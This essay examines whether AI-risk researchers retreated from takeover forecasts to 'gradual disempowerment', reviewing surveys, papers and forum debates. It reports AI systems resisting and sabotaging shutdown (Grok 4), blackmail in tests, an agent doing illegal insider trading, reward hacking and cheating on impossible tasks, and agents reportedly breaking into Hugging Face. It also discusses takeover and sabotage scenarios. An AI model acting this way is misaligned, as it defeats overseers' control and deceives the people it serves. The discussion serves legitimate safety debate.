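Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) is better evidence of how widely people held these views than individual texts are. They ran the survey in August 2020, three months after GPT-3, and published the results on 8 June 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, some independent and others at organisations such as MIRI and Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and 75 (56%) replied.

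The researchers had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had caused it:

- **Superintelligence:** one AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's book.
- **The second part of *What failure looks like*:** several AI systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence.
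- **The first part of *What failure looks like*:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future.
- **War:** developments in AI bring about or worsen a war between humans.
- **Misuse:** somebody deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war.

They could also assign probability to "other scenarios". The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15% and 18%. For "other scenarios", the median was 20% and the mean was 25%. Clarke and colleagues published only a shortened version of their results, which doesn't give a separate median for each scenario.

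Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Sixty-four percent of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. People were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

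Takeover was therefore the most discussed view before ChatGPT, but these figures don't show that it was the majority view. Two of the named scenarios are clearly takeovers, the one from *Superintelligence* and Christiano's bang, and their means add up to between 30% and 36%. The true share could be higher, because some of the "other scenarios" may also have been takeovers. When Clarke and colleagues add Christiano's whimper to these two, the median respondent's total is 50%, but that total covers misaligned AI in general, including slow failure.

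The slow scenario had about the same median as the classic one, even though its definition excluded every case in which the superintelligence scenario or the bang also happened. Someone who expected a long whimper followed by a bang, as Christiano did, would have had to count that outcome under the bang. The survey may therefore understate how many researchers expected humans to lose influence slowly at first.

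These numbers don't show how likely the respondents thought a catastrophe was. The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was also very broad, and the researchers confirmed in the comments that it could include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. And 44% of the people invited didn't answer. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Alexander's blog, points out that in earlier surveys of AI experts, the least speculative people may have ignored the questions because they thought the whole issue was stupid. That is less likely among people who worked on AI risk, though those with little faith in such estimates may still have chosen not to answer.

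The result most relevant to the charge is that 69% of respondents said they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than in their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that these respondents may not have lost faith in the scenario's premises, and may only have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. Either way, belief in the classic scenario had weakened more than two years before ChatGPT.

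According to Clarke and colleagues, many of the alternatives came after criticism of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's original scenarios, and almost all had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Claim 2 is therefore partly right, because the gradual scenarios did gain attention as the older argument lost some of its influence. But the researchers discussed this openly, before cooperative chatbots could have given them a reason to look for a new argument.

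People's beliefs changed faster than the topics they discussed. Clarke and colleagues note that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents rated it no more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), published two months before ChatGPT, still lists misaligned AI among the most discussed existential risks and notes that many of the scenarios assume AI of at least human level. It asks researchers to also consider weaker systems, including those already in use. An outsider who followed only the best-known arguments could easily have missed the slow scenarios until the papers of 2024 and 2025 named them.

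## The papers of 2024 and 2025 that named the gradual risk

Critics who call the gradual account a retreat are probably thinking of two papers, one from January 2024 and one from January 2025. Both open by contrasting a slow danger with a sudden one. When the first appeared, ChatGPT had been out for more than a year, and it was clear that language models usually did what users meant. If researchers took up the slow scenario because language models had made the takeover forecast look wrong, signs of that would most likely appear in these papers and their authors' records.

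### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes two routes from AI to existential catastrophe. Under her decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

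Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, builds on research into what she calls the ethical and social risks of AI, such as manipulation, false information, discrimination, surveillance and job losses. People who study these harms have often disagreed with people who worry about extinction. She cites Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI's social harms, because hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks the division is a mistake, since social harms could add up to the kind of catastrophe Hinton fears.

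Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the version that *Philosophical Studies* accepted, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and democracies spy on their citizens much as authoritarian states do. Then a cyberattack that uses AI cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Years of fake news have left people too divided to restore order, governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

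No AI system seizes power in Kasirzadeh's story. The story also differs from gradual disempowerment because its society breaks down, whereas the one Kulveit's group describes might run very efficiently while ignoring the people in it. The claim that the breakdown would be permanent is the hardest to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the world could not recover, because economies did recover from it.

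Kasirzadeh makes no takeover forecast of her own in the paper. She attributes that view to Bostrom, Toby Ord and others, and calls it conventional. She still considers research on how a superintelligence might fail important, and she proposes both international controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies to track the smaller harms. A critic who accuses her of retreating would need an earlier text in which she predicted a takeover. She seems to be doing the opposite of retreating, since she argues that harms people regarded as limited could be existential.

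Well-behaved language models don't count against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, because a model that does exactly what a propagandist asks is part of the problem she describes. She wants regulators to watch for critical thresholds beyond which society becomes too fragile, but she leaves setting them to later work. Until someone sets them, it is hard to say how many years of AI-related harm without a collapse should make us doubt her hypothesis.

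### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly give people a good deal of what they want. They call this alignment, a word researchers usually apply to AI systems. People bring some of it about deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest comes about because institutions can't function without human work and thought. We tend to overlook this dependence because we have never seen an economy or a state without it.

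Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and labour has received about 60% of output for more than a century. Someone can reliably buy a coffee because many people, from farmers to baristas, find it worthwhile to supply it, and because the customer has wages to pay with. If AI does the work instead, money by default stops going to workers, and the economy has less reason to produce what they want. Earlier machines didn't cause this because they took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do, whereas AI may be able to do both. The change could also begin before AI is good enough to do a job, because if firms and workers expect the job to disappear, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes automation more attractive.

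Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which the machines put to better use.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so an idea that destroyed the community holding it tended to disappear too, which limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems could create ideas, select them and pass them to one another, so an ideology hostile to humans could survive without people to spread it. As an example of a milder outcome, Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, who can use modern tools to make more elaborate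 art and share it more widely, yet have little influence over the states they live in.

Their account of the state is the one Duvenaud later gave in interviews, with more detail about force. A government can't treat its people too badly while it relies on them to serve as soldiers and police, since they may refuse orders or let a revolt succeed. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that restraint. The best evidence that dependence matters comes from states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state that stops needing its taxpayers doesn't necessarily stop serving them, however. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still needs its citizens for nearly everything else.

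These institutions are unlikely to correct each other. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the profits to pay everyone an income. That gives people money to spend but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. They also point out that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good, as when the tobacco industry used its money to sway both governments and public attitudes. Competition rewards replacing people in all three areas, so none is likely to stay under human control and correct the others.

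Kulveit's group says this sequence could happen without any AI system disobeying, but Tom Davidson and others doubt that it could go so far if AI systems were really loyal to people.

### What could count against the argument

Claim 4, that the new argument escapes the evidence that hurt the old one, has some force here. Obedient AI can't count against a scenario in which AI obeys. Good economic news may not count against it either, since Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the short run will probably look really good for the average person, because nearly everything will get cheaper and services will improve. The serious danger comes later, once the economy has grown so much that people and machines must compete for something scarce, such as land or power.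 Early prosperity would therefore be little evidence against a gradual disaster, just as friendly chatbots are little evidence against a takeover.

Kulveit's group suggest things to measure before any collapse, including the share of economic output that goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular content humans create, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. If AI did most of the work for decades while governments stayed as responsive to voters as they are now, the group's central premise would look wrong. Duvenaud told Wiblin that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on an index of gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud admitted that the claims are still vague and very hard to turn into measurements.

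Duvenaud is also trying to test methods of long-range forecasting. With Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, and others, he is training a language model only on text from before about 1930. They can measure how much probability the model assigns to real newspaper headlines from 1940, improve the method until it does well, and then apply it to a current model to forecast the 2030s. This might show whether such forecasts deserve any trust. It would not by itself show that states neglect citizens they don't need, because every state in the twentieth century needed at least some people.

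At least one forecast of gradual loss has dates. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of an "additional 50% chance" that humanity will slowly cede control to AI after AGI arrives and die out as a result. He placed 80% of that probability between 2030 and 2040. If people are still firmly in charge of industry in 2040, most of his forecast will have failed. In 2021 he had given a similar outcome at least a 10% chance and said his estimate had been falling, so he seems to have become much more worried about slow loss by 2024. The word "additional" indicates that he counted this risk on top of other dangers rather than in place of them.

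The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group depict societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, as each change reinforces the next. Yet people also act on what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could similarly provoke conflict and resistance long before AI replaces everyone, and could slow or reverse the process.

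This is a fair criticism of how little room the scenarios give to politics, but it overstates the omission. Kulveit's group discuss compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against handing over decisions. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. So they disagree with Jedlička about whether resistance would last. If a broad coalition kept people in important jobs for decades without its country losing much ground to rivals, that would be evidence for Jedlička.

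### The reasons the authors gave

Kulveit and colleagues say in their introduction that they looked beyond takeover because of a gap in what others had studied. They write that discussion of AI risk largely concerns either deliberate misuse or misaligned systems that act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, and that these two scenarios have motivated most of the research. A gradual loss of influence would call for different research and policies. They don't claim that takeover has become less likely or mention friendly language models as a reason for changing the subject.

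The paper's most detailed discussion of a language model's behaviour is about one that behaved badly. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody, manipulative and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and developers trained later models on text that included those reports. Other companies' models were then easy to coax into similar behaviour. Kulveit's group use Sydney as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly through machines. They would probably not have chosen this case if they had wanted to quietly concede that language models had turned out tame.

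People who are covering up a failed forecast don't usually admit it, so stated reasons can't settle whether the gradual risk is a retreat. But one would expect them to play down the old danger. Kulveit and colleagues instead write in their closing paragraph that humanity's future may depend both on stopping AI systems with openly hostile aims and on keeping society guided by human values. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a version that appeared at a leading machine-learning conference that July, still contrasts the gradual risk with takeover and states in its title that humanity faces an existential risk. A critic can rightly point out that this conclusion is as grave as the one takeover theorists reached. Keeping the conclusion is one part of shifting the goalposts, but the other part, a failed claim that the speaker conceals, is missing.

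One passage in Kulveit and colleagues' survey of related work does make Christiano's 2019 post look less concerned with takeover than it was. They write that the post makes the case that "sudden disempowerment is unlikely". A reader on LessWrong correctly objected that Christiano had described a sudden loss of power himself, and had only doubted the version in which AI takes its makers by surprise. The mistake could lead someone to think that slow and sudden failure had always been rival theories, although they do go on to quote Christiano's remark about "sudden breakdowns".

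The rest of that survey traces the argument to older work, some of it from outside AI safety. It cites Bostrom and Alexander, as well as the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warned in 2018 that machines might make basic necessities too expensive for people. The part about the state relies on Charles Tilly's 1990 work on why rulers made concessions to their subjects, and on a 1987 book about oil states. None of this work was a response to language models. It could still have appealed to Kulveit's group for a bad reason, but they did not have to invent an argument to replace one that had failed.

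In a LessWrong comment, someone who appears to be one of the authors wrote that, over the previous two years, they had asked many people at the major AI companies what a good future after AGI would look like. Hardly anyone had thought about it in detail, and most plans amounted to solving alignment while avoiding an arms race. This supports the explanation that the authors saw a gap. The timing doesn't rule out a retreat, though, because those two years began in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out.

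### What the authors believed before and after

David Krueger is the easiest of the six authors to clear of retreating from a failed prediction, because his 2020 report with Critch already described machines displacing people from the economy. Jan Kulveit doubted the most sudden version of takeover before GPT-4 existed. In an online comment around 2022, he told Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate, that Yudkowsky was imagining a sharp boundary between AI systems too weak to help with alignment and systems strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expected mostly continuous change, in which people who got certain things right could slow down "before hitting the abyss". That phrase suggests he still thought the danger was real.

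David Duvenaud seems to fit the charge of retreat best, since he worked on misaligned AI before writing about gradual disempowerment, but he was promoting work on both dangers at the same time. According to Forethought's *politics and power post automation*, he spent an extended sabbatical from the University of Toronto on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, he said he had run its Alignment Evals team for most of his time there. That team's main product was *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, a paper on testing whether AI models could secretly undermine the people who develop and use them, which is the kind of misalignment takeover theorists worry about. The interview came out on 1 March 2025, about a month after *Gradual Disempowerment*.

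That August, Duvenaud told Wiblin that he was "still very worried" about sudden loss of control, so gradual disempowerment was an additional worry for him. In the future he considers most likely, humanity gets some way into gradual disempowerment and then either fails to align its AI systems or suffers a much faster takeover. He thinks research on sudden loss of control is still massively underfunded, and that the question of how to keep a whole civilisation serving people is even more neglected but much harder to make progress on.

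Anyone can say they are still worried, so probabilities would be more informative. Wiblin asked Duvenaud how he divided his estimate of doom between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only a total. He put the chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%. He added that his figure would be only 5 or 10% if he thought a world of flourishing competition was valuable in itself, whoever lived in it. Most of his estimate therefore comes from futures in which more competitive beings replace us and care about nothing he values. Machines could replace us suddenly or slowly, so we can't work out the division from these two figures. Nor can we tell from the interview whether he had come to think takeover less likely than he did at Anthropic.

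Another co-author connected the two dangers more directly in a reply to a critic under the paper's announcement on LessWrong. This co-author conceded that the paper contains little about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover, but was interested in the gradual process in good part because they thought it makes takeover more likely, much as a race between AI developers does. They warned that the other co-authors might not agree with the whole reply.

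Someone who no longer took takeover seriously would be unlikely to cite it as a reason to care about gradual disempowerment. The reply also weakens the proponents' claim that the two risks are independent. If slow loss of influence is worrying partly because it could end in a takeover, strong evidence against takeover should make it somewhat less worrying. The future Duvenaud considers most likely has the same implication. The argument for gradual disempowerment can hold without takeover, as the paper maintains, but at least two of the paper's authors still consider takeover part of the danger.

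It is harder to tell what Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and Deger Turan expected before language models became capable, because their names on the paper don't show this.

### From a research paper to the news

Gradual disempowerment now receives more attention than it did. When the paper appeared, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been trying to say something similar "for a while now, with little success", and was happy to finally have a good paper to point to. Duvenaud organised a workshop on what kinds of civilisation might be stable after AGI. In December he appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (2025). The next month, 80,000 Hours released his conversation with Wiblin, *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026).

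In August 2026 Jedlička described the gradual scenarios as "a new class" that had recently emerged, and treated Kasirzadeh's paper and Kulveit's as its representatives. It is reasonable to say that the scenarios had only recently become a recognised topic in academic writing, but the idea is more than twenty years older. The class is also mixed, because Jedlička includes a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity, which is one of the main premises of the classic takeover argument. Jedlička faults these writers for neglecting sociology but doesn't accuse them of abandoning an earlier forecast.

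The idea reached a general audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The article traces the term to the 2025 paper and explains the argument with an imaginary hammer factory. The owner has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to lay anyone off, but a competitor buys robots that make hammers more cheaply, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner has to automate or close. The article extends the argument to armies and governments, and Kulveit compares states run by AI to oil states. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, adds that people who stop practising a skill lose it, so nobody may be left who can repair the systems when they fail.

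Jay Chooi, who founded a company that measures what robots can do, told CBS News that many people talk about rogue AI hacking into data centres and taking over. He thinks few realise that AI could take over simply by continuing to automate everything. By that October, agents had broken into Hugging Face and the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. CBS was introducing the slow scenario when the sudden one had become easier to believe, which fits poorly with the idea that the slow scenario is a retreat.

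Coverage like this can show roughly when an idea spread but not why, because an editor can commission an article on gradual disempowerment without sharing, or even knowing, the author's reasons for writing about it. We would also expect interest to grow after 2022 even if nobody had retreated, because language models that can draft reports, write software and answer customers made it much easier to imagine a company without employees. CBS News begins with the stream of digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and doesn't mention failed predictions. To tell these explanations apart for a particular researcher, we would need that person's estimates of both risks from before and after the models arrived.

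## How Matthew Barnett and Adrià Garriga-Alonso changed their views

According to claim 3, people moved from the takeover argument to the gradual one without saying so. Few researchers have made enough dated statements to test this, but Matthew Barnett and Adrià Garriga-Alonso have. In 2023, Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay against takeover arguments, described a gradual loss of control. Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, announced in November 2025 that misaligned AI worried him less than before, and he listed gradual disempowerment among the problems people could work on instead.

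### Barnett's tale of doom

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnett posted a comment setting out his "modal tale of AI doom", meaning the catastrophe he considered most likely. It has six steps:

1. AI systems get steadily better at almost everything.
2. People use them to automate work. Within one to ten years, the share of economic output that comes from advanced robots and AI rises from 10% to nearly all of it, and economic growth becomes at least ten times faster.
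3. Humans retire because their work is no longer worth much. They hand "all the keys of power" to AI and keep only the titles.
4. AI systems now control essentially everything, although officially they still have to obey people. At first almost all of them are happy to, even though their values differ slightly from ours.
5. Their values drift because of environmental pressures and cultural evolution. Eventually they decide that it would be better to stop listening to humans.
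6. Humans lose all power or die out, possibly within years or decades of the first AGI.

Barnett thought this was "somewhat likely" and would be very bad. He wasn't sure what to do about it, since it could happen with near-perfect alignment and no deception. However, the alignment in his story is not quite perfect, because the values are slightly wrong in the fourth step and have to get worse for the fifth to happen.

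Barnett's main reason for not putting the probability above 50% was that people can ask AI systems where things are heading and how to avoid it, if the systems aren't deceiving anyone. Carl Shulman had made a similar point to Critch two years earlier. Barnett then listed ways this could fail. There might be no remedy, or only a superintelligence might be able to find one, too late to help. People might also ignore the advice, or be unable to cooperate well enough to follow it.

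Later in 2023 he described the future he expected. He put the chance that AI would suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone in the single digits, and gave a higher figure for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. In this future, governments regulate AI before it becomes dangerous and companies spend many billions of dollars on safety. Training usually produces friendly systems because being good is simpler than lying. Competition still pushes people to automate nearly every job, including management, until AI has effective control of the world. Wages fall almost to zero, and a large welfare state supports those who own no capital. Most people are materially better off than in 2023.

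Humans therefore hand over power in both the future Barnett expected and the one he feared, but the AI systems act differently afterwards. One reader thought the better outcome was fragile, because even subtle misalignment might erase nearly all of the future's value.

These comments count against the view that the gradual scenario exists to save the takeover forecast. Barnett described a gradual takeover about twenty months before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, and he was arguing that a sudden one was unlikely, so he had no need to save that forecast. Language models may have influenced his scenario, since he wrote after GPT-4 appeared and later that year cited its good behaviour as a sign that alignment was easier than MIRI had thought. His case shows at most that a person can reach the gradual scenario without retreating from takeover, and other people may still have retreated.

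### The exchange with Kulveit

In 2025 Mechanize published another essay, which argued that the automation of all work is inevitable and that people should speed it up. Jan Kulveit replied on LessWrong that this left out the possibility that a civilisation could coordinate well enough to choose which technologies it builds. He suspected that people who had staked their careers and fortunes on making human labour worthless would try hard not to see that choice. Someone objected that Mechanize's founders had held similar views long before they started the company.

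Kulveit then compared the essay with Barnett's 2023 doom story. He wrote that the forecast was much the same, but that Barnett seemed to have gone from judging the outcome very bad to judging it good, inevitable and worth hastening. Barnett had also recognised in 2023 that people might be able to avoid the outcome by using AI to foresee it, and Kulveit thought he had forgotten this in the new essay.

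If Kulveit was right, Barnett had done almost the opposite of shifting the goalposts, because he had kept the prediction and changed the conclusion.

Barnett answered that he still largely agreed with his old comment, and that the scenario remained his best guess about how AI could go wrong. He said his wording had not made clear what he meant by disempowerment. He distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AI systems take power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes. He considers the first bad and the second probably good or at least neutral, and said he had always objected mainly to the first. As evidence, he quoted another of his comments from 2023, which said that a peaceful AI takeover "would be good".

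That quotation is good evidence that Barnett did not invent the distinction to answer Kulveit. He had drawn a similar one on 16 April 2024, when he criticised Dung's definition of disempowerment as too vague. He thought it failed to separate real disasters from a world where humans receive less than 1% of all income but live very well. Nine days later, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread he had started in 2020, Barnett listed ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists, and less inclined to support heavy regulation. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Barnett wrote that these ideas might explain why he spent so much time arguing against effective altruists.

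But the distinction between violent and peaceful disempowerment doesn't fit the 2023 story well, because people hand over power voluntarily in the third step and the AI systems stop obeying only in the fifth. If Barnett was calling only the ending "very bad", his judgement has hardly changed, but if he meant the handover too, Kulveit was right about him. The other scenario from 2023 supports Barnett's account, because he describes the same handover in it without treating it as a disaster.

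Kulveit's criticism still has some force on either reading. Barnett now wants to speed up a process he considers the most likely route to catastrophe. He argues that faster AI development will bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. He thinks violent disempowerment is unlikely enough that these benefits justify the risk, and he doubts that a pause would reduce that risk much.

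Someone asked Barnett about a case between the two, in which AI systems break no laws but buy up farmland until many people can't provide for themselves. He agreed it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, but he didn't expect it, because automation would make it easy to meet everyone's material needs. People could live on welfare, charity, help from relatives, dividends, interest or the sale of assets. A few jobs might also remain where customers prefer a human, such as childcare.

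The questioner thought there would be far too few of these jobs, and that people living on welfare would have lost their bargaining power. Another participant thought the decisive change would be in who can use force. Rulers have always needed ordinary people's labour and have usually treated them badly anyway. This participant thought rulers treated ordinary people better only once firearms made mass armies worthwhile, and that AI weapons will end that. Kulveit thought force was less special, because people can often use one form of power to gain another. For instance, a state with oil income can hire mercenaries to control its population.

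These replies point to a gap in Barnett's defence. He judges a transfer of power mostly by how it happens, while people who worry about gradual disempowerment ask what those who gave up power could do if they were later treated badly. However, this disagreement is about the future and what matters in it. Barnett has not concealed a failed forecast, and he admits that his empirical and moral views have both changed.

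### Garriga-Alonso on alignment by default

Garriga-Alonso comes much closer to the move that critics describe. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he argued from the behaviour of language models that intent alignment "is basically happening". He was not completely convinced but was becoming more so, and he invited readers to attack the weak points in his argument. In the classic story, training an AI hard on an imperfect measure of what people want makes it value the wrong things. Garriga-Alonso observed that developers keep training models harder, but the models mostly get better at doing what their developers intend. He compared them to the world's smartest twelve-year-old, very nice and somewhat naive.

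Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes mostly from reinterpreting experiments that others had taken as warnings. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had set up a simulated trading firm with an AI agent. Colleagues told the agent about a coming merger, warned it that trading on the news would be illegal, and said that everyone was counting on the agent. It bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks it was trying to please managers who seemed to want the trade but not the blame for it. The rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when Apollo's instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it.

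He also cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity and then trained the model to avoid setting it off. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He had expected the training to teach models far more reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), but he thought each new release reduced it. The evidence on jailbreaks was less favourable. Researchers at FAR AI, a safety research group, found that larger models were not consistently harder to trick unless they received special training, and he called the results "basically a wash".

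Garriga-Alonso anticipated the reply that current models are too weak to attempt a takeover. He pointed to the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. He argued that models are bad at hiding things there, and that nobody had seen one scheming to take over the world, even though their training data is full of stories in which AI does so. He thought that if models wanted power, they would at least have mentioned it by now.

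He concluded that existing tools would "probably suffice", though researchers should keep taking the obvious precautions. With less need to worry about misalignment, people could turn to what he considered the world's biggest problems. His unranked list included animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, the risk of one person ruling forever and the loss of meaning from work. He also wanted to stop economic incentives from "destroying all value", and gave gradual disempowerment as an example of that danger. He wrote that markets had served people remarkably well so far, but he feared what they would do in future.

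### The objections

Many readers rejected the claim that models are honest. One said models lied to him every day and shared a conversation in which ChatGPT had invented quotations from a scanned PDF. Garriga-Alonso downloaded the file and tried the same request. The standard paid version gave him a short quotation that was in the document. When he asked for more, it replied that it couldn't read the file. He attributed this to unreliability more than dishonesty, but called it "a bit of an update". Another reader cited Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of impossible tasks even though it was told in the prompt to say so if a task couldn't be done.

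It is hard to know how much evidence such cases provide about takeover. One commenter compared the models to a small child who denies taking a cookie to put off trouble, before she has any idea of misleading someone. On this view, models make things up because nothing has taught them to care whether they are right, and we don't yet know whether more capable models will stop or become better liars.

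A stronger, though familiar, objection to the argument about the chain of thought was that a model too weak to take over has no reason to plan a takeover. One commenter said that he sometimes dreamed of ruling the world, but that his work emails would show only schemes about promotions and negotiations. Another thought the chain-of-thought argument could equally be used to show that a future AI will never do anything that present models don't. Garriga-Alonso answered that models already know about instrumental convergence, so one that really wanted something should at least consider seeking power.

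He then looked at experiments on whether models resist being shut down. In one condition, Grok 4 sabotaged the shutdown almost every time, while other models either never did or did so about 40% of the time. He agreed that this was real resistance, but noted that few models kept resisting when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. He also conceded that the blackmail Anthropic had found in its tests was "pretty bad", and that alignment might be hard after all if models kept generalising badly and developers had to fix every case separately.

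His more general argument is an induction. Each generation of AI will be only a little smarter than the last, so an aligned model can help supervise and train the next, which will be aligned too. He admitted that the world is more complicated than this and that the process might not be stable. Small failure rates compound over generations. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on good values, the values will last twenty generations about 82% of the time, but at 95% per generation they will last that long only about 36% of the time.

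In September 2026 a commenter wrote that the post had "not aged well". That seems fair for some parts. Garriga-Alonso had been confident that reward hacking was shrinking, which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face that July. He had also dismissed worries about data centre security, though he soon conceded that he had forgotten about model theft. But the agents were not trying to take over the world, so their actions didn't refute his central observation.

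### Updating or retreat

Garriga-Alonso replaced one worry with others, citing the behaviour of language models. But he wasn't shifting the goalposts, because he announced the change in the title of his post and spent most of it explaining why he thought the older argument was wrong.

Garriga-Alonso also gave up part of the conclusion. He told colleagues that existing alignment tools will probably be enough, which someone defending the view that AI companies should slow down is unlikely to say. But when a commenter guessed that AI would disempower humans by default, he "kind of" agreed, though he expected it to happen because AI would outcompete people economically, and said he had no idea what to do about it. He also thought oligarchy was fairly likely. A critic could reasonably say that he kept the belief that humans would lose power and changed the explanation.

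Keeping that belief can be rational. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of a sudden takeover, and a 25% chance of gradual disempowerment if no takeover happens first. The overall chance of gradual disempowerment is then 25% of 60%, or 15%. If this person sees that language models are friendly and lowers the chance of takeover to 5%, the chance of gradual disempowerment rises to about 24%, even though they have learned nothing new about economics or politics. This assumes that the same evidence doesn't change the 25% estimate. If obedient AI would also help people keep control of their institutions, that estimate should fall too.

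Garriga-Alonso gave no probability for gradual disempowerment before or after he changed his mind, so we can't check whether he reasoned like this. He came closest to giving a probability for misalignment when he answered a thought experiment. A commenter imagined a company that wanted an AI to prevent anyone else from building AGI until 2125, interfere with human life as little as possible, and then shut itself down. Garriga-Alonso didn't think any company could get so far ahead of the others, but if one did, he put the chance that alignment would fail at about 5%. Another commenter, who was broadly optimistic about alignment, thought the company would be more likely to fail than succeed.

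The discussion also offers some evidence about motives. One commenter welcomed the post but found it emotionally difficult, after spending almost a whole career hoping to solve a nearly impossible problem. Someone replied that it felt less meaningful to go from being a hero to merely being careful. People in that position might well look for another grave danger to work on, and "What's next?" is a request for one. Garriga-Alonso recognised this temptation, and warned in the post that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger. His list also includes problems that don't threaten humanity's survival, such as factory farming, which would be an odd choice for someone who only wanted a new reason to expect doom.

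The same commenter said that many AI safety researchers thought alignment was going better than expected, and reported that one of them, Ethan Perez, had recently moved on to other problems because he was less worried about takeover. If so, several people have changed their views in the way critics suspect, but they are discussing it in public. Others had moved in the opposite direction. One researcher who had worked on training models not to scheme wrote under the same post that misalignment had turned out to be at least as hard a problem as it had looked a year earlier, because models surprised their developers with reward hacking and increasingly noticed when they were being tested.

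Another reader doubted that we could tell from AI systems' good behaviour which future we were in. Companies might tell the systems to maximise profits, and the systems might obey until nothing else of value was left. Or the systems might gain control of most of the world while serving shareholders, then slowly start to pursue goals they had held all along. Humans lose influence gradually in both cases, and alignment seems to succeed in both, but it actually succeeds only in the first. Garriga-Alonso replied that his list already covered the first case. The second is closer to Barnett's doom scenario, except that Barnett's AI systems acquire their unwelcome values later.

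### Both worries at once

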